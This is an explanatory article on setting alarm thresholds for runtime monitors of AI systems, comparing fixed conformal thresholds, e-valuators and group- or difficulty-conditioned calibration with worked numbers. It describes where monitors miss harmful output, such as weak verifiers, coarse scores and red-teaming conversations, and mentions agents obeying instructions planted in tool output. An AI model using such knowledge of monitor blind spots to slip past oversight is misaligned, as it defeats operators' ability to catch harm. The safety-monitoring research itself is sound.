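# Fixed and difficulty-conditioned alarm thresholds in the runtime monitoring of AI systems

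## How a monitor turns a score into an alarm, and why mixed traffic is a problem

A runtime monitor scores another AI system's inputs, internal activations or outputs while that system is in use, and can raise an alarm when a score looks bad enough. The operator decides what happens after an alarm. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs automated checks on every request to its Fable models, and most of the requests they block can go to a less capable model instead. An operator can also cut a reply off partway or send the case to a slower, more accurate second monitor.

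Monitors differ mainly in what they read. A text classifier is a second language model that reads the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to catch requests and replies that could help someone make chemical weapons. Their output classifier produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can stop a reply in the middle. The drawback is that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve the model.

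A probe needs much less compute. It is a small classifier that reads activations, the internal numbers that the monitored model already computes to produce its next token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than language models have.

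Verifiers score reasoning step by step. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) had two language models solve maths problems and used a verifier's running estimate of the probability that the solution was correct. A lower probability is more suspicious, so one minus the probability can serve as a suspicion score.

From that point on every monitor works alike. It compares the suspicion score with a threshold, a number that somebody chose beforehand, and raises an alarm if the score is higher. Kramár and colleagues write the whole decision in one line:

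alarm = 1 if σ(f(X) + b) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here X stands for the activations, f for the trained probe, b for a constant, σ for a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ for the threshold. Training determines f and b but not τ, which depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

### Why false-alarm rates have to be so low

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of harmful cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a monitor's detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all possible thresholds.

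Harmful cases are usually rare, so even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce too many false alarms to be usable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. At that rate, a million messages would include 500 with such signs, and a monitor that detects 90% of them would catch 450. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also flag 49,975 of the other 999,500 messages, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. At 1%, there would be 9,995 false alarms, and about 4% of alarms would be genuine. The genuine share would reach 31% at 0.1% and get close to half only at around 0.05%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

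How bad a 4% hit rate is depends on what an alarm does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system in which a lightweight first classifier only selects exchanges for closer review, so it could flag roughly 10% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues were far stricter about alarms that users would notice. They set thresholds so that 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, would trigger one, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The older system of Sharma and colleagues flagged 0.38%, and Cunningham and colleagues write that this rate, together with the computing it required, made that system less practical to deploy.

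The usual one-number summary of a monitor carries very little information about this region. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The area covers false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% take up only one hundredth of the horizontal axis. If a monitor's detection rate in that range fell from 100% to zero and the rest of the curve stayed the same, its AUROC would drop by at most 0.01.

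*SPARC* (2026), a study of recognising speakers from transcripts of their speech, shows this effect clearly, although it is not about safety. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B had nearly identical AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.789. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, GPT-5-mini detected 27.7% of true matches and Llama 13.3%. At 0.1%, they detected 12.1% and 1.1%. Part of the gap may arise because Llama tends to give coarse, round-number scores, but anyone deploying it would have to work with those scores too.

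Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied AI agents that had read malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting which attempts would end with the agent carrying out the instructions. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so at least once. The two results are not directly comparable, because the AUROC is per attempt, while the budget applies to cases of ten attempts each. The alarm unit, which is whatever an operator counts one alarm against, can be a token, a step, a reply, a session or a whole task. A false-alarm rate for one unit is not the rate for another, since false alarms add up over a long session.

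### Reading a threshold off harmless traffic

Suppose an operator wants a false-alarm rate of at most α. The standard recipe starts with a calibration set: n harmless cases that played no part in training the monitor. The operator scores them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes as the threshold the score at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 harmless cases and α = 1%, k is 990. The threshold is the 990th lowest score, and nine calibration cases lie above it. This is just a high quantile of the harmless scores with a small correction for the finite sample.

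This works because, when a new harmless case is ranked by score with the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, provided nothing sets it apart from the others. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten. The chance of that is 1%, and ties can only lower it. This family of methods, called conformal calibration, is attractive because it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

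Schirmer and colleagues use a more general version. Restated for suspicion scores, their rule picks the lowest threshold at which

(number of harmless calibration cases flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If each case has a single score (for a chain of reasoning, the score of its worst step), this is the same as the rank rule. A threshold at the k-th lowest score flags n − k cases, and the condition n − k + 1 ≤ α(n + 1) rearranges to k ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α).

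The formula also shows how much data the operator needs. At α = 1%, with fewer than 99 harmless cases, k is larger than n and there is no finite threshold. The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the threshold from a particular set can give a higher false-alarm rate. Gao sets a stricter requirement, 95% confidence that the chosen threshold keeps the rate within budget. This takes at least log(0.05) / log(1 − α) independent harmless cases, or 59 for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget. One of Gao's four test settings had only 23 harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold.

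The condition that nothing sets the new case apart is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new cases together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this condition, but live traffic may well not. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor for robots whose threshold comes from scores on successful runs, with a bound on false alarms that holds under exchangeability. The robots then face tasks that were absent from the calibration runs, so the bound is no longer guaranteed. There is still decent evidence for the threshold, because scores on successful runs looked much the same for familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

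Even when exchangeability holds perfectly, the guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it bounds the false-alarm rate averaged over all traffic. An operator could meet a 1% target exactly while flagging almost nobody who asks about cooking and a large share of those who ask about chemistry. A conditional guarantee would bound the rate within each group, but the rank rule does not provide one when applied to pooled traffic.

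### What makes an input difficult

"Difficult" has several meanings in this field, and they come apart.

An input is hard for the monitored model if the model is likely to get it wrong. Difficulty therefore depends on both the model and the input. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of problems from a standard maths collection, while Mistral-7B solved 26%.

An input can also be hard for the monitor to judge even when the model can easily answer it. For example, a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked is an easy question, but it superficially resembles a request for help with an attack. Kramár and colleagues call harmless cases like this "hard negatives".

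Inputs also vary in length and tasks in their number of steps, and length alone can make a monitor less accurate. One of the probe designs Kramár and colleagues tried flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other designs raised almost no false alarms on the same long prompts. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe, and every monitor they compared it with, got worse at separating harmful passages from harmless ones as more text came before them. They add that the content differed too, so length may not be the whole cause.

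Real data often mix these. The table shows how false-alarm rates moved between kinds of harmless traffic while each monitor's settings stayed put.

| Monitor | Easier harmless traffic | Flagged | Harder harmless traffic | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science test | 26.05% |
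| Kramár and colleagues | Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | Short hard negatives | 6.71% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | Hard negatives spread over several turns | 11.48% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Coding sessions | 0.56% | Single cybersecurity requests | 5.73% |

The GPQA questions are hard for both the model and the monitor. Sharma and colleagues attribute the monitor's difficulty to the classifier's limited grasp of technical chemistry, and larger classifiers did raise fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness. Exam questions also trigger more false alarms than real conversations do. On 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of what the model itself refused, against 0.38% for production traffic as a whole. The chemistry rate is far below 26% but still about nine times the overall rate. The last row probably understates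 the gap, because a coding session can run to a million tokens and gives the probe far more chances to misfire than a single request does.

Some of this unevenness is deliberate. Kramár and colleagues compare monitors using an error measure that weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a hard negative, because they consider an occasional false alarm on a hard negative acceptable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists, but went ahead because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Outside testers also encountered uneven treatment. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the rate at which Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model varied across benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

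### A running example

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 80% of traffic is easy for the monitor to judge and 20% is hard. In both groups, the suspicion scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for easy cases and 1 for hard ones, so a typical harmless hard case scores one unit higher than a typical harmless easy one.

With a fixed threshold t, the overall false-alarm rate is

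0.8 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 0.2 × [1 − Φ(t − 1)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This equals 1% when t is about 2.77. At that threshold the monitor flags about 0.28% of easy harmless cases and 3.9% of hard ones. Out of 100,000 harmless cases there are about 1,000 false alarms. Roughly 230 come from the 80,000 easy cases and 770 from the 20,000 hard ones, so a fifth of the traffic produces 77% of the false alarms. Someone with a harmless but hard request is nearly 14 times as likely to set off an alarm as someone with a harmless easy one.

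This result is consistent with the rank rule. Applied to a large pooled sample of this traffic, the rule would give a threshold very near 2.77, and the promised 1% false-alarm rate would hold, but only for this mix of cases. If hard cases grew to 40% of traffic, the same threshold would produce a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, even if neither kind of case scored any differently.

To give each group a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator needs a threshold of 2.33 for easy cases and 3.33 for hard ones. The overall rate is still 1%, but easy cases that score between 2.33 and 2.77 now set off an alarm, and hard cases that score between 2.77 and 3.33 no longer do. Some of those hard cases will be harmful, and how many the monitor misses depends on where harmful scores fall. The operator has to choose between a single threshold, with harmless people who make hard requests setting off most of the false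 alarms, and a threshold that depends on the input's difficulty and context.

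## The case for one fixed threshold

In the running example, a single threshold flagged harmless hard cases nearly 14 times as often as harmless easy ones. The case for a fixed threshold is that a simpler rule is worth this imbalance.

A fixed threshold is easier to audit than one that depends on difficulty. An auditor who knows the threshold can score a sample of harmless traffic and count the alarms. If the threshold depends on difficulty, the auditor also has to check the difficulty estimate, which may come from another fallible model. With a fixed threshold, users also can't try to get their requests placed in a category with a more lenient threshold, and the operator can set the threshold using all the calibration data instead of dividing it among groups.

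An operator can also partly adjust the imbalance. Gao notes that the operator can require the false-alarm rate to stay within budget in the worst group rather than on average. A single threshold can meet that requirement if it is high enough. In the running example it would have to be 3.33, which flags 1% of harmless hard cases and about 0.04% of harmless easy ones. But it misses harmful easy cases that score between 2.33 and 3.33, which a separate threshold of 2.33 for that group would catch.

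### The alarm rule and its two guarantees

Schirmer and colleagues made the main recent case for a fixed threshold in July 2026, in a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their monitor works while the model is still writing. At each step, which can be a token, a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation, a verifier scores the output so far. In terms of suspicion scores s₁, s₂, … the rule is:

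raise an alarm at the first step t where s_t > τ

The threshold τ is the same at every step and for every input. An output sets off an alarm if its highest score exceeds τ, so the false-alarm rate is

R(τ) = Pr(max s_t > τ, given that the output is harmless)

The false-alarm rate here is measured per whole output, so it already includes false alarms that build up over many steps, provided the calibration outputs are about as long as the new ones.

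Schirmer and colleagues choose τ in one of two ways. The first is conformal risk control, the rule already described for picking the lowest threshold at which (number flagged + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any loss that never exceeds some maximum B and never grows as the threshold rises. Their general condition is

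n/(n + 1) × R̂(τ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R̂(τ) is the average loss on the calibration set. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and silence as 0, so B is 1 and the condition reduces to the counting rule.

The proof uses the ranking argument given earlier. If the operator could add the new harmless case to the n old ones and pick the lowest threshold that flags at most a share α of all n + 1, the new case's chance of setting off an alarm would be at most α. The operator does not know the new score, so the "+ 1" in the numerator makes the worst assumption, that the new case will be flagged. The resulting threshold is at least as high as the imagined one, and a higher threshold can only remove alarms, so the chance is still at most α.

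The last step requires that the loss never grow as the threshold rises, which is always true of false alarms under a single threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that can rise and fall, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve existing versions of the procedure.

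This guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The second method limits the risk that an unlucky calibration set leads to a false-alarm rate above α. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) compute an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at each threshold. They choose the lowest threshold at which the bound is at most α and remains so at every higher threshold. The true rate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

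For yes-or-no losses the bound can come straight from the binomial distribution. A threshold that flags k of the n harmless calibration cases passes if

Pr(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ

In words, if the true false-alarm rate were as high as α, a count as low as k would be unlikely. Bates and colleagues say that operators should always use this exact version when the loss is 0 or 1. Schirmer and colleagues used the more general Hoeffding–Bentkus bound instead, which replaces the left-hand side with the smaller of two quantities:

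exp(−n × h) and 2.718 × Pr(Bin(n, α) ≤ k)

Here h = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)), and r = k/n is the share flagged. Since a false alarm is a yes-or-no loss, their high-probability monitor was somewhat more conservative than necessary. As Gao points out, the high-probability guarantee also requires the calibration cases to be independent draws, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

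### A calibration by hand

Suppose an operator has 19 harmless outputs and will accept a false-alarm rate of 20%. The operator first reduces each output to its highest step score, so an output whose steps score 0.12, 0.30, 0.72 and 0.25 becomes 0.72. Suppose the five highest of these 19 scores are 0.91, 0.84, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.58.

Conformal risk control requires (k + 1)/20 ≤ 0.2, so the threshold may flag at most three of the 19. The lowest threshold that meets this limit is 0.66, because only scores strictly above the threshold raise an alarm.

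This example of the high-probability version uses δ = 10%. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no alarms among 19 cases would be 0.8¹⁹, or 1.4%. The chance of at most one would be 8.3%, and of at most two 23.7%. Only the first two are below δ, so the exact binomial rule allows at most one alarm and gives a threshold of 0.84. Under the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, the smaller of the two quantities is 18% with one alarm, which is above δ, so no alarms are allowed and the threshold rises to 0.91.

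| Method | Alarms permitted among the 19 | Threshold | Chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 3 | 0.66 | 46% |
| Exact binomial bound | 1 | 0.84 | 8.3% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | 0 | 0.91 | 1.4% |

The last column assumes independent cases and no ties. The 46% is compatible with the guarantee, which covers only the average.

A harmful output might have steps that score 0.20, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.88. The monitor would stop it at the third step with a threshold of 0.66, stop it at the fourth with 0.84, and miss it with 0.91.

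The best statistical argument for pooling is that more data lets the threshold use more of the permitted false-alarm rate. With 999 harmless cases and the same targets, the exact binomial rule permits about 183 alarms, or 18.3% of the cases, which is less than two percentage points below the 20% limit. If the operator splits the cases into groups of about 100 and calibrates each separately, a group of 99 may have only 14 alarms, or 14.1%, which is about six points below the limit. Conformal risk control avoids this loss on average, but splitting the data raises the standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate from about 1.3 percentage points to about 4.

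The penalty for splitting is not always large, though. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026), a study of systems that choose which sensors to consult, found almost no penalty for separate calibration when each group had its own confidence level. There was a penalty when all the groups had to share one overall error allowance, and on the dataset with the smallest groups almost no guarantee was possible. The pooled threshold, which mixed easy cases with hard ones, exceeded its 10% error cap on two of three benchmarks. Stability is only a modest argument for pooling. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), a study of image classification, separate thresholds varied more between data splits than a shared one in five of eight settings, but they worked better for the worst-off group.

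An operator with millions of harmless conversations has enough to split them, at least into large groups. To limit misses, the operator needs harmful examples, which are much scarcer. Schirmer and colleagues show how to do this with the same method, by calibrating on harmful outputs and choosing the highest threshold at which (number missed + 1) / (number of harmful outputs + 1) stays within the limit. A 5% limit on the miss rate requires at least 19 harmful outputs, or, as with false alarms, 59 for 95% confidence. Ten separate thresholds would need ten times as many. In Schirmer and colleagues' maths experiments, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but keeping it low caused many false alarms.

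### The contest with the e-valuator

The obvious objection to such a simple rule is that it discards information. It judges each step separately, so a slow rise in suspicion counts for nothing until one score crosses the line. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, built a monitor that uses the whole history of scores. At each step it computes

M_t = p(scores so far, if the output will fail) / p(scores so far, if it will succeed)

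A ratio of 3 means that the scores so far are three times as likely in a failing output as in a successful one. These two likelihoods are unknown, so the method trains a separate classifier for each step to predict success from the scores up to that point. It then converts the prediction into the ratio by dividing out the base rate of failure.

The alarm level can be set in two ways. The first, which Schirmer and colleagues call the "anytime" version, raises an alarm when M_t ≥ 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. If the ratios were exact, this would keep the false-alarm rate within α however long the output ran. The second, the "PAC" version (for "probably approximately correct"), takes the highest ratio from each output in a separate set of successful ones and uses the exact binomial rule to set the alarm level.

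Both versions compare a score with one fixed cutoff, but they use different scores. In terms of the verifier's raw scores, however, the cutoff depends on the step and on everything that came before it, so comparing the two versions is relevant to whether a constant threshold is good enough.

Schirmer and colleagues ran it on three datasets, giving every monitor the same verifier scores and calibration data:

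- MATH is the maths collection mentioned earlier, with solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B. The verifier was a process reward model, a type that scores individual steps of reasoning.
- FineHarm consists of single exchanges, some with harmful replies. The verifier was a small language model fine-tuned on this dataset to detect harm token by token.
- Anthropic's red-teaming data consists of longer conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies out of a model. The verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier.

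The researchers measured the false-alarm rate, the detection rate (or statistical power) and the detection delay, which is how far into the output the alarm came. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary published by deeplearning.ai, gives approximate results for a false-alarm target of 20%. The single threshold in the table comes from conformal risk control.

| Data | Detected, single threshold | Detected, e-valuator | Point of alarm, single threshold | Point of alarm, e-valuator |
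|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

In the first three rows, the simple rule performs almost as well. Its false-alarm guarantee also held throughout, while the anytime e-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%. The anytime version's guarantee requires exact ratios, but the classifiers only estimate them.

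In the red-teaming row, the single threshold did clearly worse than the e-valuator. It missed about two thirds of the harmful conversations, while the e-valuator missed less than half. The single threshold's earlier alarms are weak compensation, because detection delay is averaged only over the conversations a monitor catches. A monitor that catches only the conversations that turn harmful early will have a short average delay.

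Sadhuka and colleagues had also tested a fixed threshold, and it did worse than the e-valuator. One of their baselines applies the exact binomial rule directly to the verifier's raw scores, much like Schirmer and colleagues' high-probability monitor. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this baseline detected 36% of failures at a false-alarm target of 40%, while the e-valuator detected 78%. The e-valuator was also usually faster. On MATH, at a target of 30%, it stopped failing attempts after 5.5 steps on average, while every baseline took at least 6.8.

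The HotpotQA gap looks larger than it is because the two monitors had different false alarm rates. The baseline's actual rate was 12% and the e-valuator's was 31%, so the fixed threshold left most of its 40% allowance unused, possibly because its scores were coarse. For tool-using agents, Sadhuka and colleagues had Claude Haiku 3.5 write out a probability of success after each tool call. If those probabilities cluster on a few round numbers, moving the threshold changes the false alarm rate in large jumps, and the next setting may exceed 40%. Combining several scores into a ratio gives finer gradations.

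The two studies used different models and verifiers, and each found its own method better, so neither is conclusive. But the results suggest that a single threshold does well when the verifier is good at the task, as on FineHarm, and that the history of scores helps more when the verifier is weak or its scores are coarse.

### A weak score against a simple rule

Schirmer and colleagues also tested how much the verifier matters. For Mistral's MATH solutions, they replaced the process reward model with the probability Mistral had assigned to each token during generation, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. They scored each step by its least probable token, on the theory that a very unlikely token suggests an error.

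Near a false-alarm target of 30%, the monitors detected more than 90% of wrong solutions when they used the reward model, but only about 50% when they used token probabilities. All four monitors did worse with token probabilities, including both e-valuators, so the more elaborate rules did not make up for the weak signal. The choice between a single threshold and an e-valuator made little difference on this dataset, so an operator with a limited budget would do better to spend it on the verifier. The red-teaming result limits how far this generalises, because the choice of rule made a 22-point difference there.

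These experiments also allowed far more false alarms than most deployed systems could tolerate. In the test of token probabilities, the target false-alarm rates ranged from 5% to 50%, and the lowest of these is fifty times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed. A rule that does well at 20% may not do well at 0.1%, where the outcome depends on a few extreme scores.

### What the experiments leave open about difficulty

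Schirmer and colleagues name two limitations. The monitor can perform only as well as the verifier that supplies its signal, so it has the same blind spots, computational overhead and vulnerability to deliberate attack. It also uses the same threshold at every step, although a verifier's scores may drift systematically from early steps to late ones. They suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

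Neither limitation concerns difficulty, which the experiments did not test. The e-valuators vary their treatment by step and score history, but none of the monitors set its threshold by problem difficulty, topic or type of user. MATH, FineHarm and the red-teaming data each had their own verifier and calibration, so no single threshold had to cover very different kinds of traffic. The results therefore support one threshold per task, but they do not show that one threshold would work for all of an operator's traffic.

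For the two maths models, the share of alarms that are right can differ greatly even when the false-alarm rate is the same. At a false-alarm rate of 20% and the detection rates in the table, a thousand solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a 90% success rate, would produce 180 false alarms and 75 correct ones, so 29% of alarms would be right. A thousand solutions from Mistral-7B, which has a 26% success rate, would produce 52 false alarms and 592 correct ones, so 92% would be right.

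Something similar could happen within one model's output, between problems that are easy for it and those that are hard. Schirmer and colleagues report error rates for each dataset as a whole, not by difficulty, and their July paper appears to be the only version so far. MATH labels each problem with one of five difficulty levels, so anyone with the monitor's scores could compute the false-alarm and detection rates at each level without collecting new data.

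## The case for a separate threshold for each group

None of the experiments with fixed thresholds applied one threshold to very different kinds of traffic. When a monitor does this, a good average can hide poor results for particular groups. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) gives the example of a prediction method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and for no women.

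Real gaps can be much larger. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) used conformal calibration on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the method outputs a set of candidate labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. The sets included the correct label 89.8% of the time overall, but 50.8% of the time for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

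### Calibrating each group alone

The simplest repair is to sort the harmless calibration cases into groups that don't overlap, for example by topic, and apply the rank rule inside each one. If group g has n_g harmless cases, its threshold is the score at rank

k_g = ⌈(n_g + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest. The monitor compares each new case only with the threshold for its own group. Vovk writes the same rule as a p-value, restated here for suspicion scores:

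p = (number of harmless calibration cases in the group that score at least as high + 1) / (n_g + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α. For example, if a chemistry question scores higher than all but one of 199 harmless chemistry questions, p is 2/200, or 1%, so the monitor raises an alarm when α is 1%.

Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter whose best-known canvases consist of separate rectangles. Vovk, Lindsay, Nouretdinov and Gammerman first proposed it in *Mondrian Confidence Machine*, which is included in Vovk's archive of early papers, *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*.

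The earlier ranking argument also applies to each group separately, because cases that are exchangeable overall are also exchangeable within a group. The operator must define the groups without looking at the calibration cases, but may use the monitor's training data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, allows groups that depend on the input, on the true label, or on both. The standard recipe for monitors already uses one such group, defined by the true label, because it calibrates on harmless cases only.

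*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) compared pooled and separate calibration on simulated particle-physics data, divided into six bins with rising background levels. The p-values of ordinary events should average 0.5 in every bin. With pooled calibration, the average ranged from 0.66 in the lowest bin to 0.33 in the highest, so ordinary events in the highest bin looked suspicious merely because of the bin they were in. Calibrating each bin separately brought the average to 0.5 in all six.

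Separate thresholds also keep the false-alarm rate steady when the mix of traffic changes. In the running example, the fixed threshold's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.7% when hard cases grew from 20% to 40% of traffic. With thresholds of 2.33 for easy cases and 3.33 for hard ones, the overall rate stays at 1% for any mix, because each group's rate is 1%. Separate thresholds don't help if the scores change within a group, for instance because people start asking a new kind of hard question.

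Vovk proved that guaranteeing the false-alarm rate for every possible input is useless when inputs are so varied that no exact input has a real chance of recurring. A monitor that kept the chance of a false alarm within 1% for every input, whatever the traffic looked like, could flag virtually no input, harmful or not, more than 1% of the time, so it would detect harmful inputs no better than random alarms would. For this reason, *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) and related work aim for guarantees over a limited family of groups.

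Equal false-alarm rates may also be the wrong goal. Suppose harmful cases in the running example score on average three units higher than harmless cases of the same difficulty, with the same spread. The fixed threshold of 2.77 detects 59% of harmful easy cases and 89% of harmful hard ones, while the separate thresholds detect 75% in each group. If the same fraction of each group is harmful, separate thresholds detect 75% overall and the fixed threshold detects 65%. But if more than about 53% of harmful cases are hard, the fixed threshold detects more. An operator who expects this can still use separate thresholds and allow a higher false-alarm rate for hard cases. Vovk points out that different categories may call for different error limits.

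### A tree of groups

Plain Mondrian calibration has no rule for groups with too few cases, and it treats each group's guarantee separately. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by arranging the groups in a tree.

Their system answers multiple-choice questions and abstains when its suspicion score is above the threshold, so abstaining counts as an alarm. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, so a less confident answer has a higher score.

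Salem and colleagues limit the mistakes that get through, measured as the share of wrong answers among all the answers the system gives. The miss rate would instead be the share of wrong answers that get through. Their measure suits a model that is often wrong, but it would be a poor target for rare misuse. If one message in 2,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm lets through traffic that is 0.05% harmful, which meets a 10% limit. An operator could use the same tree to limit false alarms by counting flagged harmless cases instead.

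With an error limit α of 10% and a confidence of 95% (so δ is 5%), the procedure is:

1. Build the tree. The root contains every question. Below it are domains, such as science, and below each domain are easy, medium and hard questions. Drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration questions.
2. Divide δ by the number of groups in the tree, counting the root. With five groups, each gets 1%. This is the Bonferroni correction. It works because the chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are related.
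3. Start with the most specific groups. For each of 100 candidate thresholds, count how many calibration questions the system would answer (n) and how many of those answers are wrong (k). Compute an upper bound on the true error rate, and keep the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most 10%. If there isn't one, the group gets no threshold.
4. Set aside the questions that these groups would answer, and calibrate the parent group on the rest. Continue up to the root.
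5. For a new question, try the threshold of its most specific group first. If that group has no threshold, or the score is too high for it, try the parent, and so on. Abstain if the question fails at every level.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the error rate r that solves

Pr(Bin(n, r) ≤ k) = δ / (number of groups)

The bound is at most α exactly when the threshold passes the binomial test described earlier, with the smaller δ.

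The test is strict for small groups. Suppose a difficulty group has 115 calibration questions, about as many as each group in the main experiment, and the system answers all of them. If its true error rate were 10%, the system would have a 0.8% chance of making at most four mistakes and a 2.2% chance of making at most five. With a 1% allowance, the threshold therefore passes only if the system makes at most four mistakes, an observed error rate of at most 3.5%.

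Step 4 is needed because a question that fails its own group's threshold can still pass a more lenient one higher up. The questions that reach a parent group this way are harder than average, so a parent threshold calibrated on its full group would be too lenient for them. The guarantee covers the answers given at each level of the tree, so hard questions that pass at the root are averaged with everything else that passes there. It therefore doesn't bound the error rate for all hard questions together.

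The second technical gap is that the main experiments reuse the same calibration questions at every level, which breaks exchangeability slightly. Salem and colleagues estimate that this adds less than one percentage point on average to the chance of failure, although their worst-case estimate on their small dataset was 34 points. Using separate data at each level removes the problem, and the share of questions answered fell by only 0.6 to 5.5 points when they did this.

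### What the tree achieved

The main test used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions with four options each. In each of 500 trials, Salem and colleagues calibrated on a random half of the questions and tested on the other half. They counted a violation when more than 10% of the answers given in the test half were wrong.

| Model | Violations, global threshold | Violations, tree | Questions answered, global threshold | Questions answered, tree |
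|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0% | 0% | 84.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 0% | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.4% | 3.0% | 29.4% | 8.4% |

The tree reduced the count of violations to zero for Qwen and Llama, but it also lowered the share of questions they answered by 37 and 22 percentage points, respectively. With 500 trials, a true violation rate of up to about 0.6% could still produce a count of zero. Gemma's confidence was a poor predictor of whether its answers were correct, so the tree let it answer very few questions.

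The global threshold should have produced violations in at most 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration sets, but the Clopper–Pearson bound already allows for sample size. The search over 100 thresholds is a likelier cause, because the bound is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, and keeping the most permissive of many makes it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by chance. The test halves are also so small that the measured error rate can exceed 10% when the true rate doesn't.

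Qwen's violation rate fell to zero only when the three difficulty groups were added. With the root alone, it was 11.0%. Adding a group for science, ARC's only domain, reduced it to 5.4%, but that group contains the same questions as the root, so the improvement came entirely from the stricter confidence level.

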